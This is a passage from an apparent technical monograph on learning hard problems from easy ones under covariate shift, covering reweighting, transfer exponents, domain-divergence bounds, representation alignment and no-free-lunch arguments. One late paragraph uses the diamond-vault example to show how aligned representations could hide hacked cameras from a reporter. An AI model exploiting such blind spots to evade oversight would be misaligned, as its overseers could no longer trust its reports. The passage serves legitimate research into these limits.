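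Let $U$ be the uncovered set, the problems that can occur under $Q$ and cannot occur under $P$. The reweighted average equals the part of the hard error that lies outside $U$. The rest lies between zero and $Q(U)$, the share of hard problems in $U$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)]\big] \;\le\; R_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)]\big] + Q(U).$$

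If a rule gets 10% of the problems wrong at each level up to five, and half of the hard problems are above level five, its error on hard problems is between 5% and 55%. More easy data makes the two ends of this interval more precise but doesn't bring them closer together. Narrowing the interval requires an assumption that ties the answers on $U$, the region with no training data, to the answers elsewhere. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) likewise report in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* that their learning rates still hold when the supports do not overlap, with an additive term for the mismatch. The bound is useful when $Q(U)$ is small, for example when only 2% of hard problems go beyond anything in training. If all the hard problems lie outside the support of $P$, the bound only places the error between 0 and 1.

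The gap shows up in the average of the true weights under $P$. With full overlap this average is exactly 1, because $\sum_x p(x)w(x) = \sum_x q(x) = 1$. With partial overlap it is $1 - Q(U)$, which is 0.5 here. This check requires the true density ratio. Usually people estimate the ratio from an unlabelled sample of hard problems, and common methods force the estimated weights to average about 1. Kernel mean matching, one of several methods that Feng and Tian describe, chooses weights that make the easy sample resemble the hard sample on a large set of features, while keeping their average near 1. In the five-step example, any weights that meet this condition are about twice as large on average as the true ones, and the estimate becomes the error on the covered half, reported as the error on all of $Q$.

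The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either. If we rescale the weights to average 1, their second moment falls from 20.4 before the cut to 2.4 after it. The effective sample size per training example therefore rises about eightfold when half of the hard problems disappear from training. Feng and Tian describe an infinite density ratio as "not fixable in general".

### Thin coverage

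Between a bounded density ratio and a missing region there are cases where easy problems become rarer and rarer near some hard ones without running out. Kpotufe and Martinet measure this with the transfer exponent. Let $B(x,r)$ be the set of problems within distance $r$ of $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two problems. The pair $P$, $Q$ has transfer exponent $\gamma$ if, for some constant $C > 0$, almost every hard problem $x$ and every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$ satisfy

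$$P(B(x,r)) \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\frac{r}{\Delta}\Big)^{\gamma}\, Q(B(x,r)),$$

and $\gamma$ is the smallest number for which this is possible. As we zoom in on a hard problem, the easy problems nearby may become scarcer relative to the hard ones, but no faster than $r^\gamma$. A bounded density ratio gives $\gamma = 0$. If any part of the support of $Q$ lies outside the support of $P$, then $\gamma$ is infinite.

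The exponent determines how much easy data is worth. Suppose that problems have $d$ features, that the probability of each label changes at a limited rate from one problem to the next, and that $Q$ spreads its mass fairly evenly. Then, up to constants, $n$ easy examples are worth

$$n^{\frac{2+d}{2+d+\gamma}}$$

hard ones. With one feature and 10,000 easy examples, that is 1,000 hard examples for $\gamma = 1$ and 100 for $\gamma = 3$, and it tends to a single example as $\gamma$ grows. The discount in the ten-level example was a constant factor of 20, which more data can pay off at a constant price. Here the price rises with the amount of data. Kpotufe and Martinet show that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the closest labelled problems, achieves this rate, and that in the worst case no learner improves on it by more than a constant.

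The exponent $\gamma$ also depends on how the hard problems differ from the easy ones. If the hard problems form a thin slice of the easy ones, such as a plane through a cube, the density ratio does not exist, but $\gamma$ is only the difference in dimension, here 1. If the hard problems vary in a way that the easy ones never do, $\gamma$ is infinite. Transfer can therefore work from a broad set of easy problems to a specialised set of hard ones but fail in the opposite direction.

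A single thinly covered spot can raise the transfer exponent even if it hardly affects the average hard problem. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over the hard problems instead:

$$\rho_h(P,Q) = \int \frac{1}{P(B(x,h))}\,dQ(x).$$

Here $h$ is a radius, not a prediction rule. The expected number of draws from $P$ until one lands within $h$ of $x$ is $1/P(B(x,h))$, so $\rho_h$ is the average number of draws from the easier distribution $P$ needed to find a problem similar to one drawn from the harder distribution $Q$. Despite the name, a larger value means less similarity. With ten levels of difficulty and a radius below one step, $\rho_h$ is about 204. It would be 10 if we drew from $Q$ itself, so the ratio is again 20.4. If $P$ contains no problems with more than five steps, $\rho_h$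 is infinite.

Their theory covers problems with noisy numerical answers. They predict the answer to $x$ by averaging the answers of the training problems within a chosen radius, and show that the best achievable error depends on how fast $\rho_h$ grows as $h$ shrinks. Suppose $Q$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the density of $P$ is proportional to $|x|^\gamma$, an example from Kpotufe and Martinet in which easy problems become rare near zero. For $\gamma = 1/2$ the density ratio is unbounded, but $\rho_h$ grows no faster than it does without a shift, so the error falls at the usual rate and halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data. For $\gamma = 3$ halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data, while the transfer exponent alone would suggest 8 times. The second moment of the weights is infinite for $\gamma = 3$, so the bounds of Cortes and colleagues give no guarantee even though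 learning is possible.

When no training problem lies within the radius, the averaging method predicts zero by default, and users cannot tell this zero from a prediction that the data supports.

### Why many features make overlap rare

The ten-level example described each problem by one number. Real problems have many features, and small differences in each can add up to an enormous difference between $P$ and $Q$. Cortes and colleagues express the second moment through the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions that is additive over independent features, so the second moments of those features multiply. For two bell curves with the same spread and centres half a standard deviation apart, the second moment is 1.28, a negligible loss. With 20 such features it is 148, and with 100 it is about 70 billion.

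The same calculation shows how similar the distributions must be for reweighting to stay practical. If 1,000 independent features all shift by the same amount, keeping the second moment below 100 requires the means for easy and hard problems to be within 7% of a standard deviation of each other on every feature. It is unreasonable to expect this of hard problems, which people chose because they differ from the easy ones.

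A detector that guesses from the text whether a problem is hard can put a lower bound on the largest density ratio. If the ratio never exceeds $b$, then any set of problems with probability $s$ under $Q$ has probability at least $s/b$ under $P$. A detector that flags 90% of hard problems must therefore also flag at least $0.9/b$ of the easy ones, or 0.9% when $b$ is 100. If it flags less than 0.9% of them, the ratio exceeds 100 somewhere. Adding features never makes the best possible detector worse, and it never lowers the second moment of the weights, because the weight on a coarser description of a problem is an average of the weights on the finer one.

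The fuller description that preserved covariate shift in the marble problems therefore also makes overlap between $P$ and $Q$ less likely. This matters less if the distributions differ in only a few features, because, as Feng and Tian point out, the density ratio can then depend on those features alone, however many others there are. If hard problems differed from easy ones only in their number of steps, the one-number example would be accurate. That simplification isn't available when hard problems also bring in new vocabulary, subjects and methods.

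### When the weights are unnecessary

Shimodaira found that, in large samples, the density ratio is the best weight when the model cannot represent the true relation between inputs and answers, and equal weights are best when it can. Feng and Tian explain that if the model class contains the true probabilities of the answers, those probabilities give the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore under any mixture of inputs.

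Suppose the correct answer to problem $x$ is $x^2$, and a learner that can only fit straight lines trains on easy problems uniform on $[0,1]$. The hard problems are uniform on $[0.5,1]$. The best line for the easy problems is $x - 0.17$, and the best line for the hard ones is $1.5x - 0.54$. Reweighting would find the second line, and the first has 16 times its mean squared error on the hard problems. If the learner can fit parabolas, it recovers $x^2$ with or without weights, and the weights only make it ignore the half of its data below 0.5.

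Feng and Tian also present a bound by Ge and colleagues for this favourable case, with no density ratio in it. The excess loss on hard problems is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(I_Q I_P^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $I_P$ and $I_Q$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply easy and hard problems determine each parameter of the model. For a line through the origin, with easy problems uniform on $[0,1]$ and hard ones uniform on $[1,2]$, the trace is 7, so the shift costs a factor of seven even though the supports do not overlap. This is extrapolation by a correct parametric model, and it is only as good as the assumption that the line continues.

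More flexible classes can also do without weights, but they again require overlap. Kernel methods predict from a linear combination of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and their function classes can have infinitely many dimensions. If such a class contains the true function and the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted estimator achieves the best possible convergence rate. If only the density ratio's second moment is finite, *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that the unweighted estimator still converges to the truth, but more slowly, and that weighting restores the best rate up to logarithmic factors.

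The weights may also make little difference for large neural networks. A network that fits every training label exactly has zero training loss whatever positive weights we attach, so the weights do not change which networks minimize the training loss. Zhai (2025) warns in *Contextures*, a thesis on representation learning, that reweighting usually does not work as expected under a shift. It can even produce a worse rule than ignoring the shift would.

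Doubly robust estimation reduces the dependence on an accurate density ratio. It starts from two preliminary estimates, $\hat w$ of the density ratio and a pilot model $\hat f_0$ of the answers. The learner then chooses the rule $h$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P} \hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i - h(x_i))^2 - (\hat f_0(x_i) - h(x_i))^2\Big] + \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_Q}\big(\hat f_0(x'_j) - h(x'_j)\big)^2,$$

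where the $x_i$ are $n_P$ labelled easy problems with answers $y_i$ and the $x'_j$ are $n_Q$ unlabelled hard ones. The second sum pulls $h$ towards the pilot model's answers on hard problems, and the first uses the easy labels to correct the pilot's mistakes. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) gives the first guarantees for this method with a finite sample. The bias from the preliminary estimates is at most four times the product of their errors, so one good estimate can make up for a poor one, and two errors of 0.1 contribute 0.04. In ordinary reweighting the error of the estimated ratio enters the bound undiminished.

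The guarantee still assumes that the true function belongs to the learner's class and that the density ratio is finite everywhere. The second condition fails if the easy problems stop at five steps. The formula's first sum then has no terms for longer problems, so the learner copies the pilot model on them as closely as its class allows, with no easy labels to correct it.

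## What do divergence bounds say about hard problems?

Reweighting compares $P$ and $Q$ problem by problem, but a learner does not need them to match that closely. It chooses among the rules in its class $\mathcal{H}$, so a difference between $P$ and $Q$ can mislead it only on problems where two of those rules give different answers. Divergence bounds use this fact and hold whether or not $P$ and $Q$ overlap.

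### The bound and its proof

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer et al., 2010) proves the best-known bound of this kind, for problems with yes-or-no answers. It starts from a cruder bound. If the correct labels stay the same, a rule's hard error exceeds its easy error by at most the largest gap $|P(B) - Q(B)|$ over all sets of problems $B$, because the set on which the rule errs is one such set. This gap, the total variation distance, can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and the maximum includes sets that have nothing to do with the rules in $\mathcal{H}$.

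Their remedy is to count only the sets on which two rules of the class disagree. Let $D_P(h,h')$ be the share of easy problems on which $h$ and $h'$ give different answers, and $D_Q(h,h')$ the share of hard ones. The HΔH-divergence is

$$d(P,Q) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| D_P(h,h') - D_Q(h,h') \big|,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. Let $h^*$ be the rule in the class with the smallest sum of easy and hard error, and let $\lambda = R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$ be that sum, the joint error. Then every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

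$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The proof goes from the hard problems to the easy ones and back by way of $h^*$. Wherever $h$ errs on a hard problem, either $h^*$ errs too or the two rules disagree, so

$$R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + D_Q(h,h^*).$$

Both rules belong to the class, so by the definition of the divergence their disagreement on hard problems is not much larger than on easy ones:

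$$D_Q(h,h^*) \le D_P(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P,Q).$$

And if two rules disagree on an easy problem, at least one of them is wrong about it:

$$D_P(h,h^*) \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*).$$

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, where $\lambda = R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$. No step requires a problem to have the same correct label under $P$ and $Q$, so the bound still holds under concept shift, which increases $\lambda$.

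Of the three terms, a learner can estimate $R_P(h)$ and, from unlabelled problems, the divergence. It cannot measure $\lambda$, which includes errors on hard problems. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the class does well on both kinds of problem, and training on easy ones cannot be expected to produce a good rule for hard ones. (The same paper extends the bound to learners that also have a few labelled hard problems, a case for a later section.)

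### Measuring the divergence with a detector

The divergence is large when some disagreement set contains most of the hard problems and few of the easy ones, or the reverse. Finding such a set is a classification task. We take equal numbers of unlabelled easy and hard problems, mark each with its origin, and look among the disagreement sets and their complements for the detector that best tells the two apart. If $e$ is the share of problems that the best detector misclassifies, the divergence between the two samples is

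$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2e).$$

A detector that can only guess has an error of $e = 0.5$, so the divergence is 0. A perfect detector gives the maximum divergence of 2. If the detector's error is 10%, half the divergence is 0.8, and the bound allows the error on hard problems to be 80 percentage points above the error on easy ones.

The estimate also has a sampling error, which depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the class, the largest number of problems that its rules can label in every possible way. With $m$ unlabelled problems of each kind and probability at least $1-\delta$, it adds at most

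$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the bound. For thresholds on a line $v$ is 1, and with 10,000 problems of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$ the term is 0.19.

For most classes, nobody can find the best detector efficiently. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) instead trains a linear detector by ordinary methods, and warns that the resulting number no longer gives a valid upper bound. A trained detector errs at least as often as the best one, so it can understate the divergence.

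That paper's experiment adapted a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, from 100 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* to biomedical abstracts. With the original three million yes-or-no features, the divergence estimated with the detector was 1.796, which corresponds to an error of about 5% in telling the two sources apart. The bound uses half the divergence, 0.90, while the tagger mislabelled 25% of the biomedical words. The comparison is rough because the theory covers two labels and the tagger had many, but the bound would have allowed almost any error rate.

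### The threshold on a line

The divergence is easy to compute for the threshold example, in which $P$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, $Q$ is uniform on $(1,2]$, and the rules answer 0 up to a threshold and 1 above it. Two rules with thresholds $s < t$ disagree exactly on the interval from $s$ to $t$. The rules with thresholds 1 and 2 therefore disagree on every hard problem and on no easy one, so half the divergence is 1. The true rule belongs to the class, so $\lambda = 0$ and the bound reads

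$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + 1.$$

No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. The calculation doesn't use the true threshold, so the result is the same at 0.5, where transfer is perfect, and at 1.5, where transfer can fail on half of the hard problems.

A cleverer proof with the same ingredients would not help. In both worlds a learner can reach $R_P = 0$, with a divergence of 2 and $\lambda = 0$. Any bound that depends on these three numbers alone must give the same value in both worlds, and it must be at least 0.5 to be true in the second. At a threshold of 0.5, the easy labels rule out both of the rules that produce the maximal divergence, but the definition still counts them. (The modulus of transfer, which a later section takes up, keeps only pairs of rules that nearly agree on the easy problems.)

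The bound is tighter when the hard problems reach only slightly beyond the easy ones. If $Q$ is uniform on $[0.2, 1.2]$, the probabilities of any interval under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most 0.2, so the hard error is at most 20 percentage points above the easy error. This maximum increase equals the share of hard problems with no counterpart in training, as in the interval for the reweighted error, but here the learner needs no density ratio.

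### Other losses and tighter distances

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced disagreement by an arbitrary loss $L$, such as the absolute difference between two numerical answers. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(P,Q) = \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[L(h(x),h'(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L(h(x),h'(x))\big] \Big|.$$

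When $L$ counts errors, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence. Suppose instead that $L$ is the absolute error, the class contains the lines through the origin with slopes between 0 and 1, easy problems are uniform on $[0,1]$, and hard ones are uniform on $[1,2]$. Two lines whose slopes differ by $s$ differ by $0.5s$ on the average easy problem and by $1.5s$ on the average hard one. The discrepancy is the largest value of $1.5s - 0.5s$, which is 1. But two lines that are 0.01 apart on easy problems are only 0.03 apart on hard ones, so a learner that fits the easy data closely extrapolates far better than the bound suggests. The bound adds the same large penalty for every rule because the discrepancy also counts pairs that are far apart on the easy data. Restricting the discrepancy to part of the class would help, but according to *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023), learners cannot estimate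 localised discrepancies in standard domain adaptation.

Mansour and colleagues also rearranged the bound. Let $h_P^*$ and $h_Q^*$ be the best rules in the class for easy and for hard problems. For yes-or-no answers their bound is

$$R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h_Q^*) + D_P(h, h_P^*) + \mathrm{disc}(P,Q) + D_P(h_P^*, h_Q^*).$$

*Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms* compares its bound with the 2010 bound, which uses $\lambda$, for a class with a single rule. If that rule errs on 10% of both easy and hard problems, the discrepancy is zero and the paper's bound gives 10%, while the 2010 bound gives 30% because it counts the easy error twice and the hard error once. The paper's bound loses this advantage when some rule in the class makes no errors on easy problems, which is common because they are easy. Then $D_P(h, h_P^*)$ equals $R_P(h)$ and $D_P(h_P^*, h_Q^*)$ equals $R_P(h_Q^*)$, so the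 paper's bound becomes $R_P(h) + \mathrm{disc}(P,Q)$ plus the joint error of $h_Q^*$. Since $\lambda$ is the smallest joint error in the class, the 2010 bound is at least as tight.

One can also choose weights for the easy problems without a density ratio, by minimizing the discrepancy between the weighted easy sample and the hard sample. Mansour and colleagues show how to compute these weights. This does not help in the threshold example, because no weighting of problems below 1 puts any weight between 1 and 2.

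Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, measure the gap with f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy. They corrected an earlier framework whose distance could overstate the difference between the domains, and their method beat the earlier one on three standard benchmarks. Their measure fixes the learner's own rule $h$ and compares it with every other rule $h'$. For yes-or-no answers, with $a = D_P(h,h')$ and $b = D_Q(h,h')$, the Kullback–Leibler version works out as

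$$D^h = \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big[\, b \ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a} \,\Big], \qquad R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \sqrt{2 D^h} + \lambda.$$

Unlike the HΔH-divergence, this measure separates the two threshold worlds. If the learner's threshold is 0.5, every rule that differs from it on hard problems also differs on half of the easy ones, and $D^h$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the learner's threshold is 1.5, the rule with threshold 2 agrees with it on every easy problem and disagrees on half of the hard ones, so $D^h$ is infinite. The bound is still vacuous in both cases, because it is at least $\sqrt{2\ln 2}$, about 1.18, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. For yes-or-no answers, the standard Pinsker inequality gives $\sqrt{D^h/2}$ instead, which lowers 1.18 to 0.59, though the true error on hard problems is zero. The joint error $\lambda$ stays in the bound, and Wang and Mao remark that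 it might be inevitable.

### When the divergence is zero

A class can also have a small divergence for the bad reason that its rules ignore whatever distinguishes hard problems. In the marble problems, "more" and "fewer" are each as common in easy problems as in hard ones. If the learner's rules depend only on which of these words appears, any two of them disagree equally often under $P$ and $Q$, so the divergence is zero. This holds even if all easy problems are plain and all hard ones are turned, which makes the supports disjoint.

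| What the rules read | Turned problems, easy / hard | Easy error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound | Hard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word only | 10% / 80% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| word and form | 10% / 80% | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| word only | 0% / 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| word and form | 0% / 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the third row, a learner sees a perfect score on easy problems and a divergence of zero, the best possible values, and then gets every hard problem wrong. Only $\lambda$ reflects this failure. Suppose instead that the hard problems are plain problems with larger numbers. The supports are still disjoint, and the easy error and the divergence are still zero, but $\lambda$ is also zero and the learner gets every hard problem right. The learner would need labels on hard problems to tell the two cases apart.

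In ordinary learning theory, if no rule in the class fits the truth, every rule has a high training error once the sample is large, so the learner can detect the problem. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that this may not happen in domain adaptation, because the true rule can agree with a rule in the class on the easy distribution and be far from every rule in the class on the hard one. They nevertheless expected such cases not to arise in realistic problems with a sufficiently rich class, because the truth is usually about as simple in one domain as in the other. That assumption is plausible for a spam filter that moves from one user to another, but less safe for a difficulty shift, since problems often count as hard because a simple rule that worked on the easy ones stops working.

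### Why flexible networks get the worst value

Enlarging the class never raises $\lambda$, since there are more rules to choose from, and never lowers the divergence, since there are more pairs of rules that might disagree. A class containing only the two constant rules, "always yes" and "always no", has a divergence of zero for any $P$ and $Q$. If the class contains every possible rule, half the divergence equals the total variation distance, which is 1 whenever $P$ and $Q$ have disjoint supports.

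A neural network is close to the second extreme. If it can compute a detector for hard problems, then the class contains both the detector and the rule that always answers 0, and these disagree exactly where the detector answers 1. Half the divergence is therefore at least $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the detector's error. With many features, detection is easy even for linear rules. In the earlier example of bell curves whose centres differ by half a standard deviation on each feature, the best detector errs 40% of the time with one feature, and half the divergence is 0.20. The error falls to 13% with 20 features and 0.6% with 100, and half the divergence rises to 0.74 and 0.99.

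Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, write that the 2010 results do not hold for high-capacity classes such as neural networks. The inequality still holds, but it is almost uninformative. The trained network may still do well on hard problems, though the bound cannot distinguish it from other networks of the same design that would fit the easy data equally well and fail on the hard ones.

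### Making easy and hard problems look alike

If the divergence is large because the rules can separate hard problems from easy ones, one remedy is to remove the information that lets them do so. The learner first maps each problem $x$ to a representation $z = \phi(x)$, chosen so that easy and hard problems have nearly the same distribution of $z$, and then predicts from $z$ alone. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues (2016) has an encoder that computes $z$, a classifier that predicts the label of each easy problem from $z$, and a detector that predicts from $z$ whether a problem is easy or hard. Training adjusts the encoder to make the classifier more accurate and the detector less accurate, which amounts to minimising the easy error and the divergence together.

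Changing the representation can lower both the divergence and the target error. In the part-of-speech experiment, describing each feature by how often it occurs with features common to both newspaper and biomedical text lowered the divergence from 1.796 to 0.211 and the error on biomedical words from 25% to 22%. A random projection lowered the divergence almost as much, to 0.223, but it discarded much of the information the tagger needed and raised the error to 56%. That loss was at least visible in training, where the tagger fitted the newspaper text badly.

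Johansson and colleagues prove that mapping inputs to a representation $z$ can never increase the divergence and never decrease $\lambda$, because the rules that use only $z$ are a subset of all the rules. Minimising the easy error and the divergence is therefore not the same as minimising the bound. The more serious failure is that it may raise $\lambda$, which is not observed.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case in which problems are points on a line. Easy problems are uniform between −1 and 0, hard ones between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere. A rule that answers 1 on that interval gets every problem right, so $\lambda = 0$. Shifting the easy problems up by 1 and the hard ones down by 1 makes both uniform on $[0,1]$, so they are perfectly aligned. But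 the correct answer is now 1 on the upper half of the interval for easy problems and on the lower half for hard ones, so any answer at a given point is wrong for one of the two groups. Easy and hard error therefore always add up to 1, and a learner with no easy error gets every hard problem wrong.

If we instead reflect the hard problems, sending $x$ to $2 - x$, they again become uniform on $[0,1]$, but now their answers match those of the easy problems exactly. Both maps have zero easy error and zero divergence, so the training objective has the same value for both, even though one transfers perfectly and the other not at all.

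### When the answers have different frequencies

Alignment is certain to cause errors if "yes" is the right answer more often among easy problems than among hard ones, or less often. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with disjoint supports. If the answers differ by more than the representations do, then

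$$R_P(h) + R_Q(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( d_{JS}(\text{answers}) - d_{JS}(\text{representations}) \Big)^2.$$

When a rule uses only $z$, the distribution of its answers cannot differ more between easy and hard problems than the distribution of $z$ does. If the distribution of true answers differs more than that, the rule must make errors on easy problems, hard problems, or both.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with pictures of cats and dogs, where cats make up half the pictures in training and three quarters in use. After exact alignment the rule must answer "cat" equally often in both, so a rule that is always right in training is wrong on at least 25% of the pictures in use. The formula above gives a much weaker bound here, that the two errors add up to at least 2.4%. Simple counting gives the 25% figure even when the rule makes errors in training. If the rule answers "cat"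 on the same share of both sets, its two error rates must add up to at least the 25-point gap between the true shares. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. It is zero in their own example on the line, where the errors add up to 1.

The frequency of each answer often changes with difficulty. Among the numbers from 2 to 120, 25% are prime, but from 121 to 500 only 17% are. A rule that read an aligned representation and made no mistakes on the easy numbers would also label 25% of the hard ones prime, so it would have to mislabel about 8% of them. The supervisor in the prime-number example mislabels 6%, so aligning the two ranges would cause more errors than copying the supervisor.

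Zhao and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network on four pairings of three collections of handwritten and photographed digits. Its accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then declined slowly, although training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, because the digits had different frequencies in the three collections, but other differences between the collections could have contributed. Johansson and colleagues isolated the effect more cleanly by using the same kind of digit images for the training and target sets and removing some digits from the target set, so that training covered everything the model would meet. The more digits they removed, the worse the adversarial network did. The representation still contained the information needed to classify the digits, since a classifier refitted on it with correct labels was almost as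 good as one trained entirely on labelled target data.

### Asking for overlap instead of equality

These failures come from demanding that easy and hard problems have the same distribution of $z$. To do without weights larger than some limit, a learner needs less: every $z$ that occurs among hard problems should occur reasonably often among easy ones. Johansson and colleagues derive a bound from this weaker requirement. It has the form

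$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(z)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{error}]\big] + S + \eta.$$

The weight $w(z)$ is the density ratio of the representations at values of $z$ where easy problems are common enough, and 1 elsewhere. $S$ is the extra probability that $Q$ assigns, compared with $P$, to values of $z$ that are rare in training, so it is zero when training covers the values of $z$ well. The remaining term $\eta$ is the error due to lost information. It equals the rule's error on hard problems minus the error it would have if hard problems had the same label probabilities given $z$ as easy ones.

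In the first row of the marble table, the word has the same frequency everywhere, so the weights are 1, $S$ is zero, and the weighted error is 0.10. The other 0.70 of the hard error is in $\eta$, so the bound is exactly 0.80. This is tighter than the divergence bound, but the learner can compute only the 0.10. An invertible representation keeps everything about the problem, which makes $\eta$ zero, but Johansson and colleagues note that it cannot improve the overlap between easy and hard problems. A representation can therefore improve overlap only by discarding information, and the learner cannot check on hard problems whether it discarded something that matters.

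Wu and colleagues build the weaker requirement into the training objective. They split the hard error into

$$R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + \int q(z)\,\big[r_Q(z) - r_P(z)\big]\,dz + \int \big[q(z) - p(z)\big]\,r_P(z)\,dz,$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the densities of the representation under $P$ and $Q$, and $r_P(z)$ and $r_Q(z)$ are the rule's error rates among easy and hard problems that share the representation $z$. The last integral is at most $\beta R_P(h)$ if $q(z)/p(z)$ never exceeds $1 + \beta$. Exact alignment corresponds to $\beta = 0$. With cats and dogs, $\beta = 0.5$ is enough to permit a perfect rule, and for the prime numbers 0.11 would do. The cost is small when the easy error is small: an easy error of 2% and $\beta = 0.5$ add at most one point. In their experiments the relaxed objective did better than exact alignment when the label frequencies differed and about as well when they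 did not.

The middle integral remains, and it depends on whether easy and hard problems with the same $z$ also have the same answers. The learner has no information about this for hard problems outside the support of $P$. The shifted intervals of Zhao and colleagues satisfy the relaxed requirement with $\beta = 0$, but their middle integral is 1 for a rule with no error on easy problems. Relaxing the alignment makes a good rule possible again without helping the learner find one.

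### When the answer depends on difficulty

Alignment suits shifts that are unrelated to the label. One benchmark that Johansson and colleagues discuss trains on black-and-white digits and tests on the same digits over colour photographs. The two domains have disjoint supports, yet models trained only on the plain digits exceed 55% accuracy, and adding unlabelled digits from the test domain helps raise this above 80%. A detector can use the background to identify an image's domain, but the background doesn't affect which digit is shown, so removing it from the representation does no harm.

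In a difficulty shift, $P$ and $Q$ differ in difficulty, and the answer to a problem often depends on its difficulty. In the threshold example, difficulty is the only feature of a problem. With the true threshold at 0.5, a learner without alignment gets every hard problem right. After exact alignment, a rule with no easy error answers 1 on half of the easy problems and therefore on half of the hard ones. The correct answer to every hard problem is 1, so the rule's hard error is 0.5. Alignment thus raises the hard error from 0 to 0.5 while lowering the observable part of the bound from 1 to 0.

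The same thing can happen in arithmetic. Suppose the task is to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 100,000. The answer is yes for about 60% of random pairs of five-digit numbers and for all pairs of six-digit numbers. A rule that uses an aligned representation and makes no errors on five-digit numbers will output yes for about 60% of the six-digit pairs and be wrong about the other 40%. Length alone would give the correct answer for every six-digit pair, but the encoder has learned to remove it from the representation.

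*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph by a different Zhao, states the general condition that alignment is appropriate only if some representation keeps the information about the label and drops only what is irrelevant to it. Problems that a supervisor cannot judge are poor candidates for alignment. In the diamond vault example of Christiano and colleagues, hacked cameras occur in complicated scenes but never in simple ones. A detector could use this difference to tell the scenes apart, and training the encoder to fool the detector would push the difference out of the representation. A reporter that read only this representation could not distinguish a hacked camera from an intact one. It also could not tell that a scene was unlike any in its training, so it would have no basis for declining to answer.

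## Do no-free-lunch theorems rule out learning hard problems from easy ones?

Each guarantee so far contains a quantity that easy data cannot determine, such as the share of hard problems outside the training support or the joint error $\lambda$. No-free-lunch theorems explain why a better proof would not remove this quantity. They concern learners that assume nothing about the true rule, and the simplest of these theorems can be proved by counting alone.

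### Eight problems, five of them labelled

Suppose a supervisor has correctly labelled the five easiest of eight yes-or-no problems, and a learner must answer the three hardest. Before any labels arrive, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible true rules. The five labels exclude all but $2^3 = 8$ of them, one for each way of answering the hard problems. The table shows the number of errors made by a learner that answers "no, no, no" and by one that answers "yes, no, yes".

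| True answers to the hard problems | Errors of "no, no, no" | Errors of "yes, no, yes" |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 0 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 3 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other learner also averages 1.5 errors. Each hard problem has the answer "yes" in four of the eight completions and "no" in the other four, so any answer is wrong in half of them. This holds however the learner arrived at its answers and however many easy problems it saw, because even five million easy labels would still leave eight completions.

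*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general version of the no-free-lunch argument. If $m$ of $n$ problems are labelled and each problem has $k$ possible answers, then $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the labels. Each answer to an unlabelled problem is correct under $k^{n-m-1}$ of these rules, so any guess is correct under one in $k$ of them.

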